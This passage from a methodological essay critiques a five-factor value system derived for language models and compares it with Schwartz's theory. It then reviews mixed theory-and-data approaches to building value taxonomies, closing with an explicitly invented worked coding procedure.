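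The analysis produced five factors:

| Factor | Words kept | Strongest words | Cronbach's alpha | Strongest correlation with a Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.957 | Benevolence (0.645) |
| Risk-taking | 24 | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.919 | Security (−0.779) |
| Rule-following | 15 | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.842 | Security (0.624) |
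| Self-competence | 6 | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.761 | Achievement (0.655) |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, evidence-based, logic | 0.722 | Universalism (0.465) |

Grouping words by correlation can put two words at opposite ends of the same factor. On the risk-taking factor, for example, "change" has a loading of 0.730 and "stability" a loading of −0.701.

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the words in a factor measure the same thing. With $k$ words and an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, its standardized form is

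$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

All five factors pass the usual alpha threshold of 0.7, but alpha increases with the number of words. The formula for alpha gives an average correlation of about 0.34 among the 43 social responsibility words and about 0.39 among the four rationality words. The rationality words therefore correlate slightly more strongly with each other, although their alpha is much lower.

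Ye and colleagues also removed words to get clear factors and a high enough alpha, leaving 92 of the 123 in their full table. This is normal when researchers develop a questionnaire, but it means they reached an alpha of 0.7 partly by selecting words. "Helpfulness", the most common value in Anthropic's catalogue, isn't among the 92, though "support" and "service" are. If all the models were equally helpful, the word wouldn't have fitted any factor.

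### How much of the structure came from the method

Factor analysis needs subjects who differ, but Ren and colleagues had found that six language models shared many priorities, scoring high on benevolence and universalism and low on power. The 21 prompts were meant to create more variety. One was "You are a helpful assistant", one was a request for concern about animal welfare, and the other nineteen were based on Schwartz's nineteen values. The prompt for achievement, for instance, was a request to answer as an assistant that "desires being ambitious and successful".

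Most of the differences between the 693 subjects may therefore come from Schwartz's theory. The risk-taking factor closely resembles his opposition between openness to change and conservation. It correlates positively with self-direction (0.595) and stimulation (0.584), and negatively with security (−0.779), conformity (−0.715) and tradition (−0.570). The prompts didn't tell models that stimulation conflicts with security, so finding that opposition isn't trivial. But the main factors might have been different if the prompts had used occupations, such as lawyer, nurse and salesman.

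Prompted values may also work differently from the values a model expresses by default. For individual Schwartz values, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) distinguishes neurons in language models that are involved in both kinds of expression, neurons specific to default values and neurons specific to prompted ones. If the two kinds differ, correlations among prompted models may not show how values are related in an ordinary assistant. Ye and colleagues could check this by repeating the analysis with the default prompt alone, though that would leave 33 subjects, far too few for 92 words.

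A more basic problem is that some of the correlations may reflect the meanings of the words, which the method was supposed to avoid. In a study of people, each person rates "change" and "stability" separately. Here, one language model scored the same answers against all 123 words. If an answer recommends a new career, the model may score it as supporting change and opposing stability simply because the words are opposites. Likewise, "equity" and "equality" will get similar scores because they mean nearly the same thing.

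To find out how much, the researchers could split the questions in half, measure support for change with one half and support for stability with the other, and check whether the negative correlation remains. If it does, models that favour change in some situations do give less weight to stability in others.

### Does the new system fit better than Schwartz's?

Confirmatory factor analysis tests a structure that researchers have specified in advance. They state which words belong to which factor, and a program estimates how strongly. The model is

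$$\mathbf{X} = \mathbf{F}\boldsymbol{\Lambda}^{T} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ contains each subject's score on each word, $\mathbf{F}$ each subject's score on each factor, $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ the loadings, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ whatever the factors leave unexplained. The program then checks how closely the correlations predicted by the model match the observed ones.

Ye and colleagues compared their five factors with the four-group and ten-value versions of Schwartz's theory:

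| System | CFI (higher is better) | GFI (higher is better) | RMSEA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, four groups | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Schwartz, ten values | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Five new factors | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.12 |

GFI is roughly the share of the observed pattern that the model reproduces. CFI compares the model with a baseline in which no two words are correlated, so a CFI of 0.68 means that the model removes 68% of the baseline's misfit. RMSEA measures the misfit that remains for each degree of freedom. The degrees of freedom ($df$) are the number of observed relationships minus the number of quantities the program could adjust. The standard formulas for CFI and RMSEA are

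$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_0 - df_0} \qquad\qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{df_M\,(n-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures the total mismatch, $M$ is the model being tested, 0 is the baseline, and $n$ is the number of subjects.

Researchers usually look for a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of no more than 0.08, and many want stricter limits. None of the three systems meets either limit, and their CFIs are far too low. The new system has the best CFI and GFI but the worst RMSEA. Ye and colleagues conclude that it fits better, but don't discuss the fact that the measures give conflicting results.

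The disagreement also suggests that the three systems weren't tested in the same way. If they had used the same words and data, the baseline and $n$ would be identical. The degrees of freedom would be almost identical too, because 92 words have more than 4,000 correlations and the systems differ by only a few dozen adjustable quantities. The system with the best CFI would then also have the best RMSEA. It has the worst, so the tests must have differed in their words, their data or how the program calculated the results.

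The tests differed at least in their data, because the researchers built their system on half of the data and tested it on the other half, but tested Schwartz's theory on all of it. They also report AIC and BIC, two measures that penalize complicated models, and both favour the new system. However, these measures are only comparable between models fitted to the same data.

The low score for the ten-value version is suspicious as well. Schwartz's ten values subdivide his four groups, so if each word stays within the same group, a model with ten correlated factors should fit at least as well as one with four, but it fit far worse. Either some words moved to a different part of the circle between the two versions, or the model left out the correlations between neighbouring values that the theory predicts.

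A program used embeddings to match each of the new system's words to the Schwartz value closest in meaning. It had to assign every word, including "accuracy", "user-centered" and "multilateralism". Bad matches would lower Schwartz's scores whether or not his theory is right. People who know the theory could have assigned the words instead, with the option to leave some out. Leaving out many words would show that the theory lacks coverage, which is a different weakness from having the wrong structure.

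Even with good assignments, confirmatory factor analysis suits Schwartz's theory poorly. It usually assigns each word to a single factor, while neighbouring values on Schwartz's continuous circle overlap. Researchers can let a word belong to two factors, but they have to specify this beforehand. A fairer test would check whether the correlations follow the order of the circle. Ye and colleagues ran such an analysis on their own five factors and found a circular pattern, with risk-taking opposite rule-following, but they didn't report the same test for Schwartz's ten values.

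### The held-out half

Testing a system on data that played no part in building it protects against factors that exist only by chance, but how much it protects depends on how the researchers divided the data. The 693 subjects are 33 models with 21 prompts each, and the researchers don't report whether they kept all 21 versions of a model in the same half. In a random division, about half of GPT-4o's 21 versions would be used to build the system and the rest to test it. The test would then show that the factors hold for the same models under other prompts, but not that they hold for new models.

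The 33 models aren't all independent cases, because seven are different sizes of Qwen 1.5 and several others are descendants of Llama 2. A stricter test would be to derive the factors from some model families and check them on the rest, and to do the same with the prompts.

Half of the data contains about 346 subjects. The researchers wanted at least five subjects per word, or 460 for 92 words, so they used bootstrapping, drawing subjects at random and allowing repeats. Bootstrapping is useful for estimating uncertainty, but repeated subjects don't add information, so it can't make up for the missing respondents.

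The paper doesn't specify when Ye and colleagues removed the 31 words. If they chose them after looking at all the data, the held-out half had already influenced the system. Whenever they did it, they could drop words that fitted their own factors badly, while Schwartz's theory had to account for the words that remained.

### Predicting safety and guiding training

A value system can be tested on how well it predicts behaviour, as well as on fit. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (2018) points out that developers of new models of human values had explained the theoretical advantages of their models, but hadn't tested whether these predicted behaviour better than earlier ones. Ye and colleagues made such a comparison for language models.

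They gave models requests from SALAD-Bench, a collection of prompts for testing safety, and measured the values in the replies. They then used a simple formula to turn each model's value scores into one number, and used that number to predict which of two models was safer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Schwartz, four groups | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz, ten values | 74% ± 16 |
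| Five new factors | 87% ± 9 |

With spreads this wide, the six-point lead over Schwartz's four groups could easily be noise. The ten-value version may have done worst because the formula had ten inputs instead of four or five. When there are few models to learn from, extra inputs make it easier to fit chance patterns in the data.

The values and the safety scores also come from the same model responses to SALAD-Bench. A refusal to help with a crime is safe by the benchmark's standard and will probably score high for rule-following too. Boyd and colleagues' essay study had the same problem. A better test would measure values in ordinary conversations and use them to predict safety on the benchmark.

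Across 17 models, value scores from ordinary advice questions had an average within-model correlation of 0.87 with scores from SALAD-Bench. However, each correlation covers only five factors, and scores from two different models might correlate almost as strongly if most models rank social responsibility high and risk-taking low.

They also found that models with more consistent values tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.73). That result depends on three models with low scores on both measures: Mistral 7B v0.1, Vicuna 7B and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen. Among the other 14, the published figures give a correlation of about zero. Weak models may be erratic in every respect, including safety.

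In the last comparison, the team trained a language model towards a target set of value scores, chosen to be as close as possible to answers people had preferred and as far as possible from answers they had rejected. Training with the new system gave a harmlessness score of −1.26 and a helpfulness score of 2.16, compared with −1.40 and 2.13 for Schwartz's ten values. The paper says the new system reached the "lowest harmlessness", but −1.26 is the highest of the reported scores. The difference in helpfulness is tiny, and without repeated training runs, nobody can tell whether the difference in harmlessness would recur.

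The two practical tests also conflict on self-competence. In the safety prediction, it had the strongest negative weight of the five factors, so models that expressed more of it were rated less safe. In training, however, the target was the maximum level of self-competence. Both could be right, since people may prefer confident answers that are sometimes less safe. In that case, someone trying to improve a model could not treat a high score on this factor as simply good or bad.

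### Are these the values of language models in particular?

Ye and colleagues present the five factors as a system suited to language models, as opposed to Schwartz's system for humans. Their main evidence of a difference is that rationality had no correlation above 0.5 with any of Schwartz's values. But its correlation with universalism was 0.465, so the conclusion depends on the choice of cutoff. Rationality also has a precedent among human values, since Rokeach's list included being logical.

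Their coverage test is inconclusive. They took 512 real conversations between people and language models, from types likely to involve values, and had a model look for the values on their list. It found at least six in every conversation and an average of 47.6, while Schwartz's ten values covered 93% of the conversations. But their list has 123 words, which gives it many more chances to match than Schwartz's ten values. The high average also suggests that the model identified values too readily.

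A comparison with people is missing. Researchers could ask several hundred people the same 123 questions, process their answers in the same way, and see whether the same five factors appeared. If they did, the factors would reflect the questions, the words or the judge rather than anything peculiar to language models. The case for a separate system would be much stronger if people's answers produced Schwartz's circle instead.

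Researchers who compare models with people still tend to use Schwartz's values, because human data for them already exists. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scores World Values Survey respondents on his ten values and clusters the people instead of the words. It finds five types of person. The rarest type, about one in ten people, scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Stimulation and power belong to different higher-order groups in Schwartz's theory, so grouping people can reveal combinations that don't appear when researchers group values.

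## Designs that combine theory and data

Researchers can combine a fixed list of values with a list built from the texts. They can start with one and correct it with the other, or apply both to the same material and compare the results.

### Five methods on the same Facebook users

In *Closed- and Open-Vocabulary Approaches to Text Analysis*, Eichstaedt, Kern and colleagues (2021) show what each approach does well. They applied five methods to the status updates of the same 65,896 Facebook users, each of whom had written at least 1,000 words. They looked for links to age, gender and five personality traits, so their results bear on values only indirectly.

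Three methods count words from fixed lists. The General Inquirer, a program from the 1960s, has 182 lists, some of which cover eight kinds of value proposed by the political scientist Harold Lasswell, such as wealth, respect and affection. DICTION has 31 lists, which its maker designed for political speeches, and LIWC has 73. The other two methods use all common words. One is a topic model with 2,000 topics. The other is differential language analysis, which correlates nearly 12,000 words and phrases with each trait and displays those with the strongest correlations.

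| Method | Lists or topics | Age (correlation) | Gender (accuracy) | Personality (average correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICTION | 31 | 0.56 | 74–75% | 0.23 |
| LIWC | 73 | 0.65 | 78% | 0.28 |
| General Inquirer | 182 | 0.68 | 82% | 0.29 |
| Topic model | 2,000 | 0.81 | 89% | 0.37 |

The topics predicted best, though with far more features. They also helped explain the other results. Men used more words from hostility lists, but the topics showed that many of these words came from writing about sport, political debate and competition. Introverts wrote about computers, books and Japanese comics, which none of the dictionaries covers well.

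The fixed LIWC lists gave a quicker overview and needed fewer users. Finding ten lists associated with a personality trait takes about 750 users, while finding 200 associated words and phrases takes about 3,000. The lists also include pronouns and other function words, which researchers usually remove before fitting a topic model.

A few words can account for most of what a word list measures. In the 2007 version of LIWC, two or three words produced half of the hits for "friends", and one of the most frequent was "honey", which usually means the food. The most frequent word in DICTION's list for liberation was "left". Its maker meant the political left, but people mostly use the word to say they left a place. In an earlier check of 100 updates containing emotion words, about half of the false hits came from ambiguous words and only 21% from negation, so handling "not" correctly would still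 leave most of the errors. Eichstaedt and colleagues advise researchers to look up the most frequent words in any list they use and have people check a sample of the hits.

Topic models have a different weakness because someone has to choose the number of topics. With 50 topics, "play" appeared in a single topic about games. With 500, music, ball games and video games had separate topics, and with 2,000, so did several kinds of video game. The models with 500 and 2,000 topics predicted personality about equally well, so accuracy couldn't be used to decide how fine the categories should be.

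The team recommends using both approaches, with dictionaries to find the broad pattern and topics to show what lies behind it. They also suggest fitting topics once on a very large collection and reusing them so that studies can be compared. This is sensible, but the reused topics become a fixed list too, and will miss whatever the original collection didn't contain.

The comparison leaves out the hardest part of predicting values, which is checking the predictions. Researchers can check a predicted age against a person's actual age, but they have no equally firm record of what that person values.

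### Extracting statements, then scoring texts against them

Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora*, built a separate tool for each approach and connected them. The bottom-up tool is a language model that reads a paragraph and writes out three kinds of statement:

- observations, which present something as a fact ("Colostrum boosts newborns' immune systems")
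- evaluations, which judge something ("Hospitals in urban areas are corrupt")
- agendas, which say what should happen ("Mothers should feed colostrum to their newborns")

The researchers derived these three kinds from the items in the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, so even the bottom-up tool has a theory-driven starting point. The top-down tool is a smaller model that classifies a text as supporting a given statement, contradicting it or doing neither. The statement can come from a questionnaire or from the bottom-up tool.

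They tested the tools separately. The top-down model reached an F1 of 0.97 on texts paired with World Values Survey statements, but only 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets. For the bottom-up tool, two judges rated lists of statements from 32 paragraphs without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. GPT-4's lists were significantly less concise than the others, and one of the two human annotators wrote better lists than the other annotator and the models. The judges couldn't tell human lists from machine lists.

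Friedman and colleagues call this human-level extraction. But with only 32 paragraphs, a moderate difference in quality could easily go unnoticed, and the better annotator outperformed the models.

One application uses interviews with mothers in India about why a woman might give her newborn colostrum (the thick first breast milk) or cow's milk. The team extracted statements from 50 documents, half for each choice, and scored every document against those statements. Documents on both sides supported the statements that mother's milk is healthy and that cow's milk is clean. The two sides differed on whether colostrum is dirty or causes fever.

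A coder using Schwartz's list of values would probably label both sides "benevolence", because both want a healthy baby. The label would be correct but would miss that they disagree about facts. Separating observations from agendas prevents the opposite mistake, which is to treat every disagreement as a conflict of values.

The team also had GPT-4 write online comments for and against standardized tests. Comments on both sides supported fair admissions, although the prompts hadn't mentioned fairness. The other main findings mostly repeated the positions the prompts had specified, so they are weaker evidence that the method discovers anything.

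The design does not produce a taxonomy. A statement about colostrum can't be compared with one about college admissions until someone puts both into broader categories.

### Topics from theory, revised with real questions

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used theory for a first draft and data for the revision. Their dataset, Re3Culture, contains answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose questions that involve conflicting values, ranked the values that mattered to their answer, and then wrote the answer.

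To organize the questions, the researchers first drew up broad topics, such as family, work and religion, from theories of society and existing value surveys, and divided them into subtopics. They then clustered the embeddings of real questions and compared the clusters with the draft list. They placed clusters that matched a topic under it, and when a recurring theme had no good match, they changed or extended the list. The final list has 15 topics and more than 100 subtopics, including "Respect for elders and obedience to parents".

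These are subjects in which values come up, and the same value can appear under many of them. Separating subjects from values made it possible to compare how people ranked values in different subjects. When Yao and colleagues converted the participants' rankings to Schwartz's ten values, conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but far below it in questions about personal life choices. Participants' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model did the conversion, so its errors may explain some of the mismatch.

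The account of the topic list doesn't specify how poorly a theme had to fit before it changed the draft. The rules for the accompanying list of values are much more explicit. The researchers collected 544,447 short value expressions, sorted them into 1,000 clusters and then repeated four operations:

1. Merge clusters whose centres have a similarity above 0.82.
2. Have a language model give each cluster a short, plain name.
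3. Split a cluster if its name fits some members much better than others.
4. Collect the expressions with a similarity below 0.55 to every centre, cluster them, and keep a new cluster if it has at least three members that are close together.

For the third operation, they measured how unevenly a name fits:

$$D_k = \operatorname{Std}_{i \in k}\big(x_i \cdot e(n_k)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of expression $i$ in cluster $k$, $e(n_k)$ is the embedding of the cluster's name, and Std is the standard deviation. A cluster with a value above 0.12 became a candidate for splitting.

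The final list has 396 values. One is "showing sincere gratitude and appreciation", which covers the fevers in the Lisbon passage, as none of Schwartz's ten values does. The process stopped because it reached its limit of ten rounds, before the list had settled. At that point 2.47% of the expressions still had no close match, and the researchers' rule was to look for new values whenever the share was 2% or more.

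The values also overlap. For 47% of the expressions, the similarity scores of the two closest values differed by less than 0.05. Five of the 50 most common values are about honesty. Two of these are "being honest and transparent" and "being honest to build trust", and participants who rank them differently may not disagree about anything.

The expressions came from language models, most of them playing members of 22 cultures. In the same paper, Yao and colleagues show that models playing members of a culture express less varied values than real members do, so the list may miss values that models rarely attribute to people. Participants could add a value missing from the options for their question, and counting those additions would directly test the list's coverage. However, the questions had to involve a value dimension from at least one of four established theories, which makes values outside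 all four less likely to come up.

### A value list for one context

*Axies* (Liscio et al., 2021) is a method that relies mainly on people to find the values that matter in a particular context. An annotator reads opinions about a subject and writes down the values behind them. A program uses embeddings to pick a next opinion unlike those the annotator has already seen, so that a few texts cover a wide range of views. Annotators then compare their lists and merge values that mean the same thing, with the program suggesting similar pairs.

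Six annotators made lists of values for two contexts, COVID-19 measures and sustainable energy, and two policy experts and 72 crowd workers evaluated the results. The researchers found that the lists suited their contexts, were consistent across annotators, and were understandable to ordinary readers. The finding about consistency is tentative because there were only six annotators.

The theory is mostly in the annotators' instructions, which explain what counts as a value. The method avoids the main weakness of Re3Culture's value list because human annotators read text written by people. But a list made for energy policy can't show whether people care more about fairness in energy than in health. To compare contexts, someone would have to match the lists to each other or to a general theory.

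### Categories from philosophy journals

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) asked which values appear in the data companies use to train language models on human preferences. A typical record contains a conversation with two possible replies, one that people chose and one they rejected.

The researchers searched nine journals, mainly in philosophy, for "human value" and collected 2,361 articles. They removed duplicates, articles they couldn't access, items that weren't research, and 1,623 articles without a useful connection to AI. They noted the main value discussed in each of the remaining 120 articles and grouped these values into seven categories. They thus worked bottom-up, but from philosophers' writing about values rather than from the texts they planned to label. They say their focus was mainly Western.

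Five annotators then labelled 6,501 texts from a dataset that Anthropic had published.

| Category | Share of texts | F1 of the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | 0.831 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% | 0.815 |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | 0.813 |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | 0.808 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | 0.629 |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | 0.649 |
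| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | 0.883 |

Agreement was high among the five annotators, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 on the 200 texts they all labelled. Like kappa, this measure corrects for chance. People who checked 500 of the classifier's labels accepted 84%. Obi and colleagues attribute the low scores for empathy and well-being to a lack of examples, but justice had the fewest examples and the highest score. A likelier reason is that requests for emotional support overlap with requests for health advice, while texts about slavery or animal cruelty are easy to recognize.

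The shares add up to 100% because every text received exactly one category, and they would do so even if the list were missing a value. The annotation also assigned values to texts that express none. For example, a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel was labeled wisdom and knowledge, although it shows only what the user wanted to find out. Anthropic's team removed questions like this before building its own catalogue.

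In Anthropic's dataset, the classifier labelled 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones as wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% of both as justice. The two texts in a pair share everything except the last reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each. It was probably labelling the user's request in most cases, so the percentages can't show which values the training rewards.

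### Checking one theory against another

Someone who writes statements or labels to fit one theory can't see that theory's gaps. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, provide a way to find such gaps, although that wasn't their main aim. They used a method called a Q-sort, asking 35 people and 12 language models to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from most to least important. Each column holds a fixed number of statements, so participants can't rate everything as important.

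The researchers gave every statement one main value from Schwartz's nineteen, then tagged it with any moral foundations and any of Curry's types of cooperation that applied. Their published counts show where the statements are concentrated.

| Theory | Most statements | Few or none |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's nineteen values | Universalism: concern (42); benevolence: caring (18) | Stimulation, humility and power: resources (0 each); hedonism (1); power: dominance (2) |
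| Moral foundations, with liberty added | Fairness (75); care (71) | Purity (13) |
| Morality as cooperation | Fairness (32); coordination (26) | Heroism (1); property (4) |

The set has no statements about excitement, which is on Schwartz's list, and almost none about bravery, which is in Curry's theory but isn't a separate value for Schwartz. Neither gap is visible when the statements are sorted by moral foundation alone, because each foundation has at least 13. Two experts had checked that the statements covered every region of Schwartz's circle, but they evidently looked at areas broader than the nineteen values, since three of those values have no statements.

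These gaps affect the results. A participant who values adventure most has no statement about it to put in the top column. Zheng and colleagues named the most common human viewpoint "Empathic Protection". But 60 of the 140 statements concern care for close others or for people in general, so even a random sort would, on average, put three or four of them in the top eight places.

Some of the zeros arise because the researchers counted only each statement's main value. One statement begins "Working hard to become rich and influential is morally admirable", and its main value is achievement. If the researchers had counted secondary values too, power over resources would have had at least one statement. The nearest statements are worth reading before concluding that a value is missing.

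### A worked procedure

The corpus and all the figures in this example are invented. A team has 1,000 passages in which people ask for advice about family and work, much like the Lisbon passage. It wants results it can compare with earlier studies of Schwartz's ten values, but it also wants to find values that those ten don't cover.

Before reading the passages, the team sets aside 200 of them at random. It also writes down its conditions for adding a category, because it will be tempted to relax them later. A new category must account for at least 2% of the value expressions, two coders must reach a kappa of 0.6 on it, and no existing value may cover more than half of its examples.

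**Coding with the fixed list.** Readers who haven't studied Schwartz's theory mark every place in the other 800 passages where a writer treats something as important, and find 2,000 expressions. Trained coders then assign 1,640 of these to one of the ten values and label the remaining 360 "none of these".

This step fails if the coders force expressions into the list. Without the "none" option, as in *Value Imprint*, no expressions would be left over to study. An overgenerous coder, as Gemini seemed to be in Wu and Piper's study, would leave too few. If the coders here had placed 95% of the expressions, only 100 would remain. Coders can also be too strict and reject an expression because its wording differs from the definition.

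The team clusters the embeddings of the 360 remaining expressions and reads the results. Forty expressions fit no group, and the other 320 form four.

| Candidate | Expressions | Kappa | Largest share that fits one existing value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 140 | 0.74 | 30% (benevolence) | Admit |
| Honesty | 90 | 0.78 | 80% (benevolence) | Reject; clarify benevolence |
| Being true to oneself | 70 | 0.35 | 40% (self-direction) | Reject |
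| Sense of humour | 20 | 0.70 | 10% (hedonism) | Reject |

Clusters may follow topics instead of values, grouping thanks to a mother with resentment of a mother. The results also depend on the number of clusters. With 40 clusters, gratitude might split into thanks to parents (38 expressions), teachers (35), friends (34) and strangers (33). All four fall below the threshold of 40 expressions, so the team would reject them and conclude that gratitude is rare. The team should repeat the clustering with other settings and random starts, as in the stability checks on other model-made taxonomies.

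To determine whether to admit a candidate category, two coders go through a mixture of expressions and decide which belong to each candidate. The kappas measure their agreement. Other coders, who know Schwartz's definitions but haven't seen the clusters, then match each expression to the closest existing value. They put 80% of the honesty expressions under benevolence. Schwartz's survey also lists "honest" under benevolence, so the original coders had been too strict.

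Each condition can exclude a real value. Humour is easy to recognize and fits none of the ten values, but only 20 expressions mention it. Being true to oneself may matter a great deal to these writers even though the coders can't agree on which expressions count. The team should report rejected candidates, since a later study with more passages might include them. Whether a candidate meets the frequency condition also depends on the first step. With the overgenerous coders, the count for gratitude would fall proportionally to about 39 expressions, one short of the threshold.

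New readers mark 500 value expressions in the 200 passages that the team set aside. Coders label each expression once with the original codebook and once with the revised one, which adds gratitude and a note that honesty belongs to benevolence. Half of the coders use the revised codebook first, so that practice doesn't favour either version.

The team calculates coverage in two directions:

$$C_{\text{text}} = \frac{\text{expressions that fit a category}}{\text{all expressions}} \qquad C_{\text{list}} = \frac{\text{categories that occur in the texts}}{\text{all categories on the list}}$$

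A low $C_{\text{text}}$ means that the list lacks some values found in the texts, and a low $C_{\text{list}}$ means that much of the list doesn't apply to these texts. A category counts only if it occurs at least five times, so that stray labels are excluded.

| Held-out sample | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions that fit | 410 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| $C_{\text{text}}$ | 82% | 90% |
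| Categories that occur | 9 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
| $C_{\text{list}}$ | 90% | 91% |
| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Labelled benevolence | 120 | 114 |
| Labelled gratitude | – | 46 |

Of the 40 expressions that now fit, 28 went to gratitude and 12 to benevolence under the clearer rule about honesty, so the team can't attribute the whole gain in coverage to adding gratitude. To tell which change raised kappa, the team would also have to test a codebook with the new rule but without gratitude.

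Power, which occurred only three times, is the category missing from both versions. The team shouldn't delete it, because its absence is a result that other studies can compare with theirs. People asking strangers for advice may be reluctant to admit that they want power.

The held-out sample protects against categories that exist only by chance in the first 800 passages. It no longer does so if the team revises the codebook after seeing the results and retests it on the same 200 passages. It also comes from the same website, so it can't show that gratitude is a useful category for company reports or sermons.

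Revising a codebook makes results harder to compare with earlier studies. With the revised codebook, benevolence falls from 120 expressions to 114, because the rule about honesty added 12 but coders now label 18 others as gratitude. If an earlier study had found benevolence in 24% of expressions, the same share as under the original codebook here, the revised figure of 22.8% would look like a slight decline in concern for others, even though only the definitions changed. The self-direction score that Smallenbroek's team converted from Rokeach's items had the same problem.

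The simplest protection is to keep both the original and the revised label for every expression. The team can use the original labels for comparisons with earlier work and the revised ones to describe its own passages. This takes more coding. It also doesn't help with the 28 expressions of gratitude that didn't fit the original list, because earlier studies using that list either left such expressions out or counted them as something else.
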